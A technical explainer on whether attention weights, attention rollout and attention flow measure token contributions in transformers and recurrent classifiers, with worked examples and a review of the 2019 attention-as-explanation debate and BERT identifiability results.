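# Attention weights and attention rollout as token attributions: credit given to tokens that play no part in the prediction

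## How attention-based scores are computed, and when a token counts as uninvolved

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In every layer, information moves between tokens. Attention weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1, set the share that each position takes from each other position. Many researchers use these weights as token attributions, which are scores for how much each input token contributed to a given output. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) called visualising attention weights "the easiest and most popular approach" to interpreting a model's decisions.

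Attention weights are appealing as attribution scores because the model already computes them and they can be read as percentages. But a weight only determines how much a token's value vector is scaled before it is passed to another position. If that vector is close to zero, the token can receive most of the attention and still contribute almost nothing.

### From tokens to attention weights

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer. Its base model turns each token into an embedding, a vector of 512 numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of six layers. (The original design has two such stacks, one for processing the input and one for generating the output; most language models now have only the second.) Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, a small network that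 transforms the vector at each position separately.

The attention part consists of several heads working in parallel, eight in this model. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value for that position. To compute its output at position $i$, the head takes the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at each position $j$ and divides by the square root of the key's dimension $d_k$. A function known as the softmax then turns the resulting scores $s_{ij}$ into weights:

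$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

The weights $a_{ij}$ are all positive and sum to 1 for each $i$, so a head cannot give every position zero weight, and one position gains weight only when others lose it. Queries and keys alone determine the weights, while the value vectors $v_j$ hold what the head passes on. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, compares this to a memory lookup, in which the weights mark the addresses that match a request and the output averages the contents found there. The formula does not tie the size of $a_{ij}$ to the size of $v_j$.

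The model then adds the heads' output to the vector that entered the layer, instead of putting it in that vector's place. This is the residual connection. Leaving normalisation steps aside, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the attention step for position $i$ as

$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_{h} \sum_{j \le i} a^{h}_{ij}\, x_j W^{h}_{OV}$$

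where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ and $W^{h}_{OV}$ combines the value matrix of head $h$ with the matrix that writes the head's output back. The feed-forward part adds its result in the same way. Thanks to the first term, a position keeps its own content even where its attention to itself is tiny. After the last layer, a language model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a second softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Classifiers often add a special classification token to the text and take their verdict from its vector.

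The restriction $j \le i$ in the sum is the causal mask. A decoder, the type of transformer that generates text, predicts each token only from the ones before it. Its heads therefore set the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives those positions a weight of exactly zero. In a matrix with one row for each position $i$, a decoder's attention weights can be nonzero only on and below the diagonal. The first token can attend only to itself, and every later token can attend to the first. Encoders such as BERT, a Google model used in much of the research on attention, have no such mask.

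### Raw attention, rollout and attention flow

The simplest attention-based score, raw attention, is the row for the output-producing position in a single layer's attention matrix, usually averaged over the layer's heads. In the first layer, the weights connect words with words. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that in higher layers the weights connect vectors that already mix several words, so a large weight on the fifth position need not be a large weight on the fifth word.

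Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways of tracing the weights back to the input. Both start from a simplified picture of a layer, in which each position adds to its own vector the attention-weighted average of the others. In matrix form the new vectors are $V + AV = (A + I)V$, where $A$ is the attention matrix and the identity matrix $I$ stands for the residual connection. Halving the sum makes each row add up to 1 again:

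$$A' = 0.5A + 0.5I$$

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices across the layers, $R = A'_L \cdots A'_2 A'_1$. Each entry of $R$ is the sum over all routes from one input token to one output position, where each route contributes the product of the weights along it.

Attention flow treats the same graph as a network of pipes. Each edge's capacity is the corresponding entry of $A'$, and an input token's score is the maximum flow the network can carry between that token and the output position. A single route can carry only as much as its lowest-capacity edge. Because each token's maximum flow is calculated separately, the scores need not sum to 1. The amount of computation grows with the fourth power of the text's length, compared with the square for rollout, and Ferrando and colleagues remark that researchers seldom use attention flow for this reason.

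The simplified layer omits the matrix $W_{OV}$ and the feed-forward part of the full layer. Weighting each term by 0.5 also assumes that attention and the residual connection contribute equally, whatever the lengths of the two vectors. Abnar and Zuidema acknowledged making "many simplifying assumptions", and they tested both scores against ablation and gradients on models without a causal mask. They warned that in decoders the mask alone would bias both scores towards early tokens. For example, if three positions spread their attention evenly over everything the mask allows, two layers of rollout from the third position give the first token 0.32 and the second 0.24, although the third position attends to both equally.

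### A token that passes on nothing

Three positions and two layers are enough to show how much the scores can differ from what the layers transmit. In this example, the positions are S, C and Q, in that order, and each layer has one head with the following weights.

| Reading position | Weight on S | Weight on C | Weight on Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Q | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

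Suppose too that the value vector of S is zero in both layers. Mixing in the identity matrix turns the rows into (1, 0, 0), (0.4, 0.6, 0) and (0.4, 0.05, 0.55). Rollout for Q multiplies the matrix by itself and takes the last row:

- S: 0.4 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.64
- C: 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.55 × 0.05 = 0.0575
- Q: 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025

The attention flow for S is the sum of what the routes from Q at the top to S at the bottom can carry. The route through S in the middle can carry 0.4, the one through C 0.05, and the one through Q 0.4, because its lower edge has the smaller capacity. The total for S is 0.85. The same calculation gives 0.10 for C and 0.55 for Q.

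Both methods rank S first by a wide margin, but S contributes nothing to Q. In each layer, Q receives 0.8 times a zero vector from S. C also receives 0.8 times zero from S, so nothing from S reaches Q through C either. Q's final vector comes only from C and Q itself. The attention matrices don't show that the vector from S is zero, so no method that uses only those matrices could detect that S contributes nothing.

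*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) similarly criticises rollout for leaving out the value vectors and the feed-forward networks. The paper also says that rollout ignores the residual connection. That is true of the formula it prints, which has no identity matrix, but not of Abnar and Zuidema's. The difference matters when comparing results, because without the identity matrix rollout would give S a score of 0.96.

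A value vector of exactly zero is an idealisation, but trained models have value vectors close to zero at attention sinks, which are tokens (often the first) that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning.

### Scores from gradients and from interventions

Researchers judge attention scores by comparing them with scores that take the whole network into account, some of which are computed from derivatives. A token's gradient score is the length of the derivative of the output with respect to the token's embedding, and it measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in that embedding. Gradient times input is the dot product of that derivative with the embedding, and it estimates the token's contribution to the output.

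Both are local, and a local slope can miss a large effect. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. Between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$ it rises from 0 to 1, but it is flat from $x = 1$ onwards, so at $x = 2$ the gradient is zero and the input gets no credit. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline input $x'$ to the real input $x$:

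$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on half of the line and 0 on the other half, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the full change in the output. In general, the scores sum to the difference between the output at $x$ and the output at the baseline. An input that the function does not depend on receives a score of exactly zero, which attention scores do not guarantee.

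Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the output score backwards, layer by layer, keeping the total constant. Each type of layer has its own redistribution rule, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains, and the rule for attention is disputed. One version, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and passes relevance only through the value vectors, so S in the example above would get no relevance.

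Ablation removes token $i$ from the input, runs the model again and records $f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$, which requires an extra run for every token. Methods differ in how they remove the token. Abnar and Zuidema replace it with a placeholder for an unknown word, while ReAgent, one of the methods that *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares, repeatedly substitutes plausible alternatives.

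Activation patching replaces an internal vector instead of a token. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which a model runs on "The Louvre is in" and its activations are saved. The model then runs on "The Colosseum is in", with chosen activations overwritten by the saved ones. If the logits shift from Rome towards Paris, the patched activations carry information about the landmark. Patching activations that handle what the prompts share, such as being in English, has no effect, however much the model relies on them.

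### What "uninvolved" means depends on the intervention

Ferrando and colleagues state the usual criterion for ablation, which is that a token has no influence if removing it leaves the probability or logit of the predicted word unchanged. But different ways of removing a token can lead to different outputs. This happens with S in a single layer of the example when C has the value 1 and both Q and S have the value 0. Before S is removed, the attention output at Q is 0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.1.

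| What happens to S | Attention output at Q |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 |
| Its value vector becomes zero (it already is) | 0.1 |
| Another token with the same key and a zero value takes its place | 0.1 |
| A token with a zero value takes its place, but Q's query matches its key only as well as C's | 0.33 |
| Deletion | 0.5 |

Deleting S removes its term from the softmax denominator, so the two remaining weights grow from 0.1 to 0.5 each, and the share taken from C rises fivefold. S has no content to pass on, but it reduces the contribution of the other tokens by taking 80 per cent of the attention. S therefore counts as uninvolved under an intervention that tests whether its content matters, but not under one that tests whether its presence matters.

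Real models behave this way too. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) reports that perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) surges when the model can no longer attend to the first tokens of a long text, and that putting line breaks in place of the first four returns it to about its earlier level. Those four tokens are therefore vital if the test is deletion, but a replacement test shows that their content hardly matters.

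*Contribution Weights* (2026) removes tokens in another way, by setting their value vectors to zero in every layer while keeping the attention weights in place. This isolates what a token passes on, so it cannot measure the crowding-out effect in the last row of the table. Deletion captures both effects together, but the shortened text may be unlike anything in the training data, and the output can then change for reasons that have little to do with the missing token.

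Such choices can decide the result of a study. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) classifies 26 explanation methods by how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they examine and how they summarise the influence. *ICE* (2026) measured the faithfulness of attributions (their agreement with what drives the output) under different interventions, and the results differed by up to 44 percentage points. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from their survey that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they want researchers to report assumptions such as what it means for a feature to be absent.

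Redundancy is a problem whichever replacement is used. Heimersheim and Nanda note that if either of two components is enough to produce a behaviour, corrupting one at a time changes nothing, so a test of single components will miss both. Similarly, in a review that contains both "excellent" and "superb", deleting either word may leave the prediction unchanged, even though the two together determine it. Calling a token "causally uninvolved" therefore means only that a particular intervention on it, with the rest of the text unchanged, left the output the same or nearly the same.

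### Three separate questions

The case against attention scores draws on different kinds of experiments that address different questions, and much of the disagreement comes from treating an answer to one question as an answer to another.

Different attention weights can give the same output. In the single-layer example, S and Q both have the value zero, so the weights (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) both produce 0.1, and we cannot tell from the output alone which of the two the head used. Brunner and colleagues prove that such alternatives generally exist when a text is long enough relative to the dimension of the value vectors. The existence of alternative weights does not make S idle, since deleting S still changes the output.

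Another way to decide whether a token is involved is to test whether changing it changes the output. This test uses ablation or patching to vary the input and ignores the attention weights. The result may not hold for a different replacement. A token can count as uninvolved even when a head has read it and passed its information on accurately, if later layers don't use that information.

Studies usually test whether the scores rank tokens by their effect with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The result again depends on the intervention. Raw attention in the single layer ranks S first, with C and Q tied behind it. This is wrong if effect is measured by zeroing the value vectors one at a time, because only C then has an effect and should rank first. If effect is measured by deletion, S is correctly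 ranked first, with an effect of 0.4 against 0.1 for C and 0.01 for Q.

A correlation across all the tokens of a text can also be high despite this error. Suppose a score ranks twenty tokens correctly, except that it puts the least influential one first instead of last. Spearman's rank correlation, the most common version, is still 0.71.

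## Altered attention weights in recurrent text classifiers

The best-known dispute over attention as an explanation dates from 2019 and concerned recurrent text classifiers, an older kind of model. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, changed the attention weights in trained classifiers and found that the predictions often barely changed. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to the method and ran their own tests on the same datasets. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, worked independently of Jain and Wallace. They erased the most-attended parts of a text one by one and counted how many they had to erase before the classifier changed its decision.

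Most of these classifiers were BiLSTMs with one attention layer, not transformers. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and updates a running summary as it goes. A BiLSTM reads in both directions and joins the two summaries at each word into one vector, the hidden state. The attention layer gives every hidden state $h_t$ a weight $\alpha_t$, and the classifier computes its verdict from the weighted sum alone:

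$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big), \qquad \sum_t \alpha_t = 1$$

Here $\theta$ is a vector of learned parameters and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes that such a model has a single attention mechanism, while a transformer has many. Researchers could therefore show one weight per word in a heatmap without choosing a layer or head.

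In a recurrent classifier, as in a transformer's higher layers, each attention weight applies to a vector that already mixes several words. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020), in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, give the example of a film review in which 80 per cent of the vector at "movie" comes from that word and 20 per cent from "the" and "good".

### Attention against gradients and leave-one-out

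Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should produce different predictions. They trained classifiers on film reviews, tweets, newsgroup posts, news articles and hospital discharge summaries. They also trained models for question answering and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another).

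To test the first expectation, they computed two scores for every word, a gradient score with the attention weights held fixed and a leave-one-out score, which is ablation by deletion. They compared each score with attention using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of word pairs that the two rankings order the same way minus the share that they order differently. A value of 0.37 means that the rankings agree on roughly two pairs in three, where chance would give one in two.

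| Dataset | Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, averaging encoder | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.30 / 0.31 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.14 |
| AG News (world or business) | 0.42 / 0.35 | 0.77 / 0.75 | 0.35 / 0.32 |
| Diabetes (discharge summaries) | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.44 / 0.38 |
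| Anemia (discharge summaries) | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.42 / 0.44 |
| CNN (question answering) | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

Cells with two figures give the average for each class. On 20 Newsgroups, attention and gradients agree only slightly more often than they would by chance.

The averaging encoder in the middle column processes each word on its own, with no recurrent network, before the attention layer takes the weighted average. Its correlations are higher partly because $h_t$ depends on word $t$ alone, so the gradient for that word contains $\alpha_t$ as a factor. In a BiLSTM, word $t$ also changes the hidden states at other positions, so the gradient covers many paths to the output and $\alpha_t$ scales only one of them. Jain and Wallace suspected the same cause, since the attention layer weights hidden states that the whole text may have influenced, but the heatmap shows those weights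 over the original words.

Jain and Wallace also considered whether the low correlations might be due to noise in Kendall's measure, since a long text contains many irrelevant words that are ranked in arbitrary order. But such noise should also weaken the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. Those two scores agreed with each other better than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average, except on the natural language inference task. Jain and Wallace left open the possibility that attention agrees with the other scores about the few most important words. They did not treat gradients or leave-one-out as the truth, and they admitted that how high the correlation should be is subjective.

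### Shuffled weights and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace first shuffled the attention weights to test whether different weights produce different predictions. For each text, they kept the hidden states fixed, randomly reassigned the trained weights to positions 100 times, and took the median change in the output. For a classifier with two classes, their measure is the change in the predicted probability.

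The paper's main example is a negative film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time". The BiLSTM put a large weight on "waste" and gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of 0.006. Attention and gradients had a correlation of 0.29 on this review. Across the datasets, shuffling also had little effect on the output for many texts with one very large weight, although a heatmap would suggest that the decision depended on a word or two.

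Jain and Wallace then used an optimiser to search, for each text, for weights that differed as much as possible from the trained ones while keeping the output within 0.01 of the original. For question answering they allowed 0.05, because small shifts add up over the larger number of possible answers. They measured the difference between the weights with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.69 for distributions that share no words. Many texts came out near the maximum. In the film review, the search moved the attention from "waste" to "was" and the output stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argued that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the verdict, so highlighting either is misleading.

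The Diabetes dataset was an exception. When the BiLSTM identified a patient as diabetic, shuffling the weights changed the prediction substantially, and the search found only weights that resembled the trained ones. Jain and Wallace attributed this to a few words that almost always indicate the diagnosis. The prediction fails if these words don't receive enough weight. There are no such words for patients without diabetes, and the search easily found very different weights for them.

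### Two objections to the method

Wiegreffe and Pinter first published their objections as a blog post, and Jain and Wallace revised their paper after the online discussion that followed. In the revised version, they concede that the adversarial weights might be unlikely under the model's own attention layer, and that a prediction may have several plausible explanations.

One objection, headed "Attention Distribution is not a Primitive", is that a trained model's attention layer computes its weights from the hidden states, using parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace instead treated every weight as an independent number and solved a new optimisation problem for each text. They therefore never produced a single model that attends to "was" in this review and to equally odd words in all the others. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019)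 adds that nobody would rely on the altered weights as an explanation, because the model never produces them.

The other objection is that "Existence does not Entail Exclusivity", meaning that attention may offer an explanation without it being the only one. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, and the classifier reduces their weighted vectors to a single number. Many combinations of weights will give the same number, so finding a second combination does not make the first a false explanation.

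Both objections weaken the claim that the adversarial heatmap is an equally good alternative explanation. They do less to weaken the more modest claim that the output did not depend on the particular weights. If the hidden states are fixed and the prediction stays the same under almost any reweighting, then it did not depend on the trained weights, however those were produced. Wiegreffe and Pinter also did not contest half of the original case, the experiments on correlation with gradients and leave-one-out, which they called "convincing". Only those experiments compare attention with the effect of the words themselves.

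### Uniform weights, trained adversaries and a simpler model

In the slides for their conference talk, Wiegreffe and Pinter list three conditions that attention should meet to explain a model faithfully. Attention should be necessary for the model to perform well, it should be hard to manipulate, and its weights should be useful outside the model that learned them.

Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether attention was needed by training BiLSTMs that had to give every hidden state the same weight. They compared the models by F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The uniform model scored 0.960 on AG News, against 0.964 with learned attention, and 0.934 against 0.942 on 20 Newsgroups. The loss was larger on IMDB (0.879 against 0.902), Anemia (0.899 against 0.938) and Diabetes (0.706 against 0.775). They dropped the two news datasets from their remaining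 tests, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This somewhat weakens the evidence from the lowest correlations in the first study, which came from 20 Newsgroups, where the classifier does almost as well without learned attention.

Attention can differ even between two ordinary models, so the effects of manipulation need to be compared with that normal variation. To measure it, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight BiLSTMs that differed only in their random starting values. Attention varied little between the models on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences from film reviews. On the negative Diabetes cases, it varied so much that the adversarial weights found there look less remarkable.

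They then trained a complete adversarial model, $a$, to imitate the predictions of the ordinary one, $b$, while attending to different words:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

TVD is the difference in the output, KL measures the difference between the two sets of weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much KL counts. Since one set of parameters has to serve all texts, the adversary has far less freedom than a separate search for each text. On IMDB, an adversary still reached an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.615, not far below the maximum, with an F1 score of 0.905 and outputs that differed from the ordinary model's by 0.022 on average. The adversary was less successful on Diabetes, where the F1 score fell to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646. Wiegreffe and Pinter judged that searching separately for each text had considerably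 exaggerated how easy attention is to manipulate, but they confirmed that adversarial weights exist for some tasks and said this should give pause to anyone looking for one true, faithful interpretation.

In the last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter moved the weights into another model, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) that processes each word independently of its neighbours. They fixed the weight of every word in advance and trained the MLP to classify the texts using these weights.

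| Weights given to the MLP | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the MLP itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the ordinary BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The MLP performed better with the BiLSTM's weights than with the weights it learned itself. On SST and IMDB, it performed worse with the adversarial weights than with no weighting. On Anemia, it performed as well with the adversarial weights as with the original ones, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute to the dataset having mostly positive cases and to the adversarial weights having stayed closer to the originals.

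Ordinary training, then, gives high weights to words that carry information about the label, which counts against the idea that attention weights are arbitrary. But a word can be informative in general without having affected the BiLSTM's prediction on a given text, and the MLP's score cannot distinguish the two. The IMDB adversary classifies reviews as well as the ordinary model does, at 0.905, although its attention weights are a poor guide to informative words. Anyone reading its heatmaps would get the wrong idea of the model. Producing it took a special training objective, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

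### How much must go before the decision flips

Serrano and Smith held attention to a lower standard. They asked whether the weights identify the most important inputs to the attention layer, regardless of which words those inputs represent. To erase an input, they set its weight to zero, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1, and reran the final classification step.

Serrano and Smith used four datasets, each with five or ten classes. The classes were question topics for Yahoo Answers and ratings for IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. Some of their models applied attention to all the words at once. Others, called hierarchical attention networks, applied it first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences. In the hierarchical networks, Serrano and Smith altered only the weights on sentences.

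Tests that removed a single input gave some support to attention weights as a measure of importance. Erasing the most-attended input nearly always changed the output more than erasing a random one, and in the exceptions the two inputs usually had similar weights. But the effects were small. In the hierarchical models with a recurrent encoder, neither removal changed the decision in 84 to 90 per cent of texts, although these models typically assigned weights to ten sentences or fewer. Serrano and Smith suggest that this may be because several sentences in a text, such as a question about sport, are each enough to classify it.

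They therefore removed inputs cumulatively, from the top of a ranking down, until the decision flipped. A good ranking should require few removals. They compared the order of the attention weights with a random order, with the order of the gradients of the decision with respect to each weight, and with the order of the products of gradient and weight. Attention often required fewer removals than the random order. But in ten of the sixteen models that had an encoder, the gradient order required fewer removals than attention for more than half of the test texts. In all sixteen, the texts where the gradient order required fewer removals outnumbered those where attention did by at least 1.6 to 1.

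Under every ranking, many inputs had to be removed before the label changed. For several combinations of model and ranking, the median share removed was 1 or very close to it, so half of the texts kept their label until almost nothing was left. These combinations include models that spread their attention over hundreds of words. The figures already exclude texts whose label never changed. The decision often did not depend on the few heavily weighted words that stand out in a heatmap.

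The test favors the gradient order, because the derivative with respect to a weight estimates the effect of changing that weight, and the test works by changing weights. Serrano and Smith did not regard the gradient order as a gold standard. They needed only to show that ranking by attention misses smaller sets, and any better ranking can show that. In 14 of their 24 models, erasing the single most-attended input flipped the decision more often than erasing the one with the highest gradient, so the gradient order often gained its lead further down the list.

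The encoder also made a large difference to how many words had to be removed before a decision flipped. Decisions flipped after far fewer removals when the encoder combined each word only with its close neighbours than when it was a recurrent network. With no encoder they flipped after fewer still, and attention ranked the inputs about as well as gradients or better. In one model without an encoder, trained on Amazon reviews, only 0.5 to 12.4 per cent of texts needed more than half of their words removed, depending on the ranking.

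### Why the output can stay the same

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, found an explanation in the classifier's last step. Because the weights sum to 1, the score before the final $\sigma$ is a weighted average of the scores that each hidden state would receive alone:

$$\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t = \sum_t \alpha_t\, (\theta \cdot h_t)$$

Suppose a text has three hidden states whose own scores are 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1. The output lies between 0.980 and 0.984 for any set of weights, so no reweighting can change it by more than Jain and Wallace's limit of 0.01. If the scores are instead 6, −0.5 and 0.5, weights of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) give an output of 0.99, and moving the large weight to the second state lowers it to 0.56.

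Trained BiLSTMs often copy information about the predicted class to hidden states throughout the text. Tutek and Šnajder classified texts from one hidden state at a time and averaged the probability of the correct class over all positions. With ordinary training, the average was 0.89 on AG News and 0.71 on SST, although most words in a sentence don't indicate its topic or sentiment. The copying was weaker on IMDB and Anemia, where the averages were 0.63 and 0.57. Shuffling the attention weights lowered the F1 score by 13.4 points on IMDB and 22.4 on Anemia, compared with 3.9 on AG News.

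They then added a training penalty that kept each hidden state close to the embedding of its own word. The F1 score on IMDB fell only slightly, from 88.3 to 87.1, but shuffling now lowered it by 43.3 points. Extra recurrent layers had the opposite effect. In preliminary experiments on IMDB without the penalty, the drop from shuffling shrank from 13.4 points with one layer to 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three.

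### What altered weights prove

The hidden state at "was" may already contain the effect of "waste", because the BiLSTM has read the review in both directions. If so, moving the attention from "waste" to "was" leaves the output unchanged because "waste" has determined both hidden states. The altered weights show that the model could make the same prediction without attending to the position of "waste", but the word may still have been responsible for the prediction under both sets of weights.

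The same gap limits the evidence in favour of attention. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, measured how much information the hidden states at each attention rank carry about the output. In BiLSTMs with the usual form of attention, the average Kendall correlation between rank and this information was 0.92, and training an adversary lowered it by no more than 0.09 on any dataset. But a hidden state can carry information about the output because it holds a copy of what another word contributed. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not extend from the hidden states to the input.

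Erasing weights can also make attention look more faithful than it is. *CVTA* (2026), a paper on forecasting from irregular time series, applies Serrano and Smith's procedure to its own model. It reports that erasing the weights of the three least-attended variables had almost no effect, and counts this as evidence of faithfulness. If those weights were already close to zero, setting them to exactly zero would almost certainly have had little effect, whatever the variables contained. The informative cases are those in which erasing a large weight does not affect the prediction, or in which removing a little-attended input from the data itself does.

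Later assessments have not settled the dispute. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side, and *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) describes Jain and Wallace's claim as "refined rather than overturned". The latter paper, on detecting fake speech, reports that the correlation between attention and the effect of interventions was 0.62 in one setting and −0.28 (not statistically significant) in another. The attention maps were numerically stable in both settings, and in the second the model kept attending to a group of voice features even though removing them lowered its error rate.

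## Different attention weights with the same output in BERT

Jain and Wallace had to search for alternative weights one text at a time. Brunner and colleagues proved that such weights must exist in BERT once a text is long enough. They call a head's attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. The heads in BERT-base have value vectors of 64 numbers, so their attention weights are not identifiable for texts of 65 tokens or more. For texts of 66 tokens or more, some of the alternatives are also valid attention weights, meaning that they are non-negative and sum to 1.

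### Why a long text leaves the weights undetermined

Let $A$ be a head's attention matrix for a text of $n$ tokens, and let $T$ be the matrix whose row $j$ is $x_j W_{OV}$, the vector that position $j$ would pass on if it received a weight of 1. The head adds $AT$ to the layer's output. The proof is about which other matrices could replace $A$ without changing this product.

1. A head first compresses every position's vector into a value vector of $d_v$ numbers. At most $d_v$ such vectors can be linearly independent, and the multiplications that follow cannot create new independent directions. The rank of $T$, which is its number of independent rows, is therefore at most the smaller of $n$ and $d_v$.
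2. If $n$ is larger than $d_v$, some rows of $T$ are combinations of others. There are then at least $n - d_v$ independent row vectors $z$ with $zT = 0$, and together they span the null space of $T$. Adding any of them to a row $a$ of the attention matrix changes nothing, because $(a + z)T = aT$. A text of 100 tokens has at least 36 such directions in BERT-base.
3. For the new weights to sum to 1, the entries of $z$ must sum to 0. This adds one condition and removes at most one direction, which leaves at least $n - d_v - 1$.
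4. The new weights must not be negative either. The softmax makes every original weight larger than zero, so there is always some room to move. If adding $z$ would push a weight below zero, a sufficiently small multiple of $z$ will not.

Step 4 guarantees that different attention weights with the same output exist, but they may be very close to the original weights. If a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, the weights on the other tokens are already near zero and can barely decrease.

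Because the head's output is exactly the same under the alternative weights, so is everything that the model computes from it, including the prediction.

### A token with replaceable weight and a large effect

The smallest example has three tokens whose values are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3. With $n = 3$ and $d_v = 1$, the only direction left after step 3 is $(1, -2, 1)$. Its entries sum to 0, and $1 \times 1 - 2 \times 2 + 1 \times 3 = 0$. Moving along it shifts weight from the middle token to the outer two in equal parts.

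| Weights | Output with values (1, 2, 3) | Output with values (1, 5, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| 0.45, 0.1, 0.45 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Suppose the head has computed the weights in the first row. The output of 2.0 alone does not show whether the middle token had a weight of 0.8, 0.1 or 0. But if the middle value changes to 5 and the weights stay fixed, the output rises to 4.4. The token therefore has a large effect on this head's output, even though the head could also have produced 2.0 with zero weight on it.

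The proof limits what we can infer about the weights from the output, but it doesn't show that a highly weighted token is uninvolved. Involvement depends on what happens when the token changes, and that depends on the weights the head actually used. By a deletion test, though, the middle token is uninvolved. Without it, the other two weights grow to 0.5 each and the output stays at 2.0, because the deleted value happened to equal the average of the other two. This result comes from the token's value, not from the existence of other weights that give the same output.

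*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites non-uniqueness as a reason to intervene on heads instead of only visualising their weights. The example shows why intervening is useful, since all three sets of weights give an output of 2.0 with the original values, and only changing the middle value makes their outputs differ. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* raises the separate problem that training can make BERT's attention weights misleading about which tokens the model uses.

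### Whether queries and keys could produce the alternatives

Wiegreffe and Pinter had objected that Jain and Wallace treated attention weights as numbers that could be set freely. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar objection to the proof. The proof considers only how a head uses its weights, but the head must also be able to produce them from queries and keys.

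The scores that enter the softmax are dot products of queries and keys, which also have 64 numbers each in a standard head. The matrix of scores therefore has a rank of at most 64, which limits the attention weights the head can produce. Taking logarithms of the weights recovers the scores up to one arbitrary constant per row, so we can calculate the scores that any alternative weights would require and check their rank.

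Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a transformer with one encoder layer on IMDB reviews and sampled reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. For each review, they constructed 1,000 alternative weight matrices that met all the conditions of the original proof. The head could not have produced any of these alternatives, because each required a score matrix of full rank, with as many independent rows as the review had tokens.

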